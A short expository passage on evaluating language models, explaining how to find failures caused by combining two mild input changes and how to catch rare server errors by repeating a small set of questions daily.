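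To attribute a failure to a combination of two changes, the evaluator has to test the original, each change alone, and both together. Duan and colleagues tested up to 1,000 combinations per question on older, task-specific models and found at least one such failure for 98% of the starting questions. In most of these failures, the two changes didn't interact in any special way. Each moved the model part of the way towards a wrong answer, and their combined effect was enough to change the answer. An evaluator with budget for more tests could therefore start by combining mild changes that each lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer.

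Rare faults are harder to catch. If a server error spoils one request in a thousand, a test of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of missing it. Even if the test hits the error, one odd answer would look like ordinary noise. To find the error, an evaluator has to repeat a small set of questions every day on the system that serves real users.
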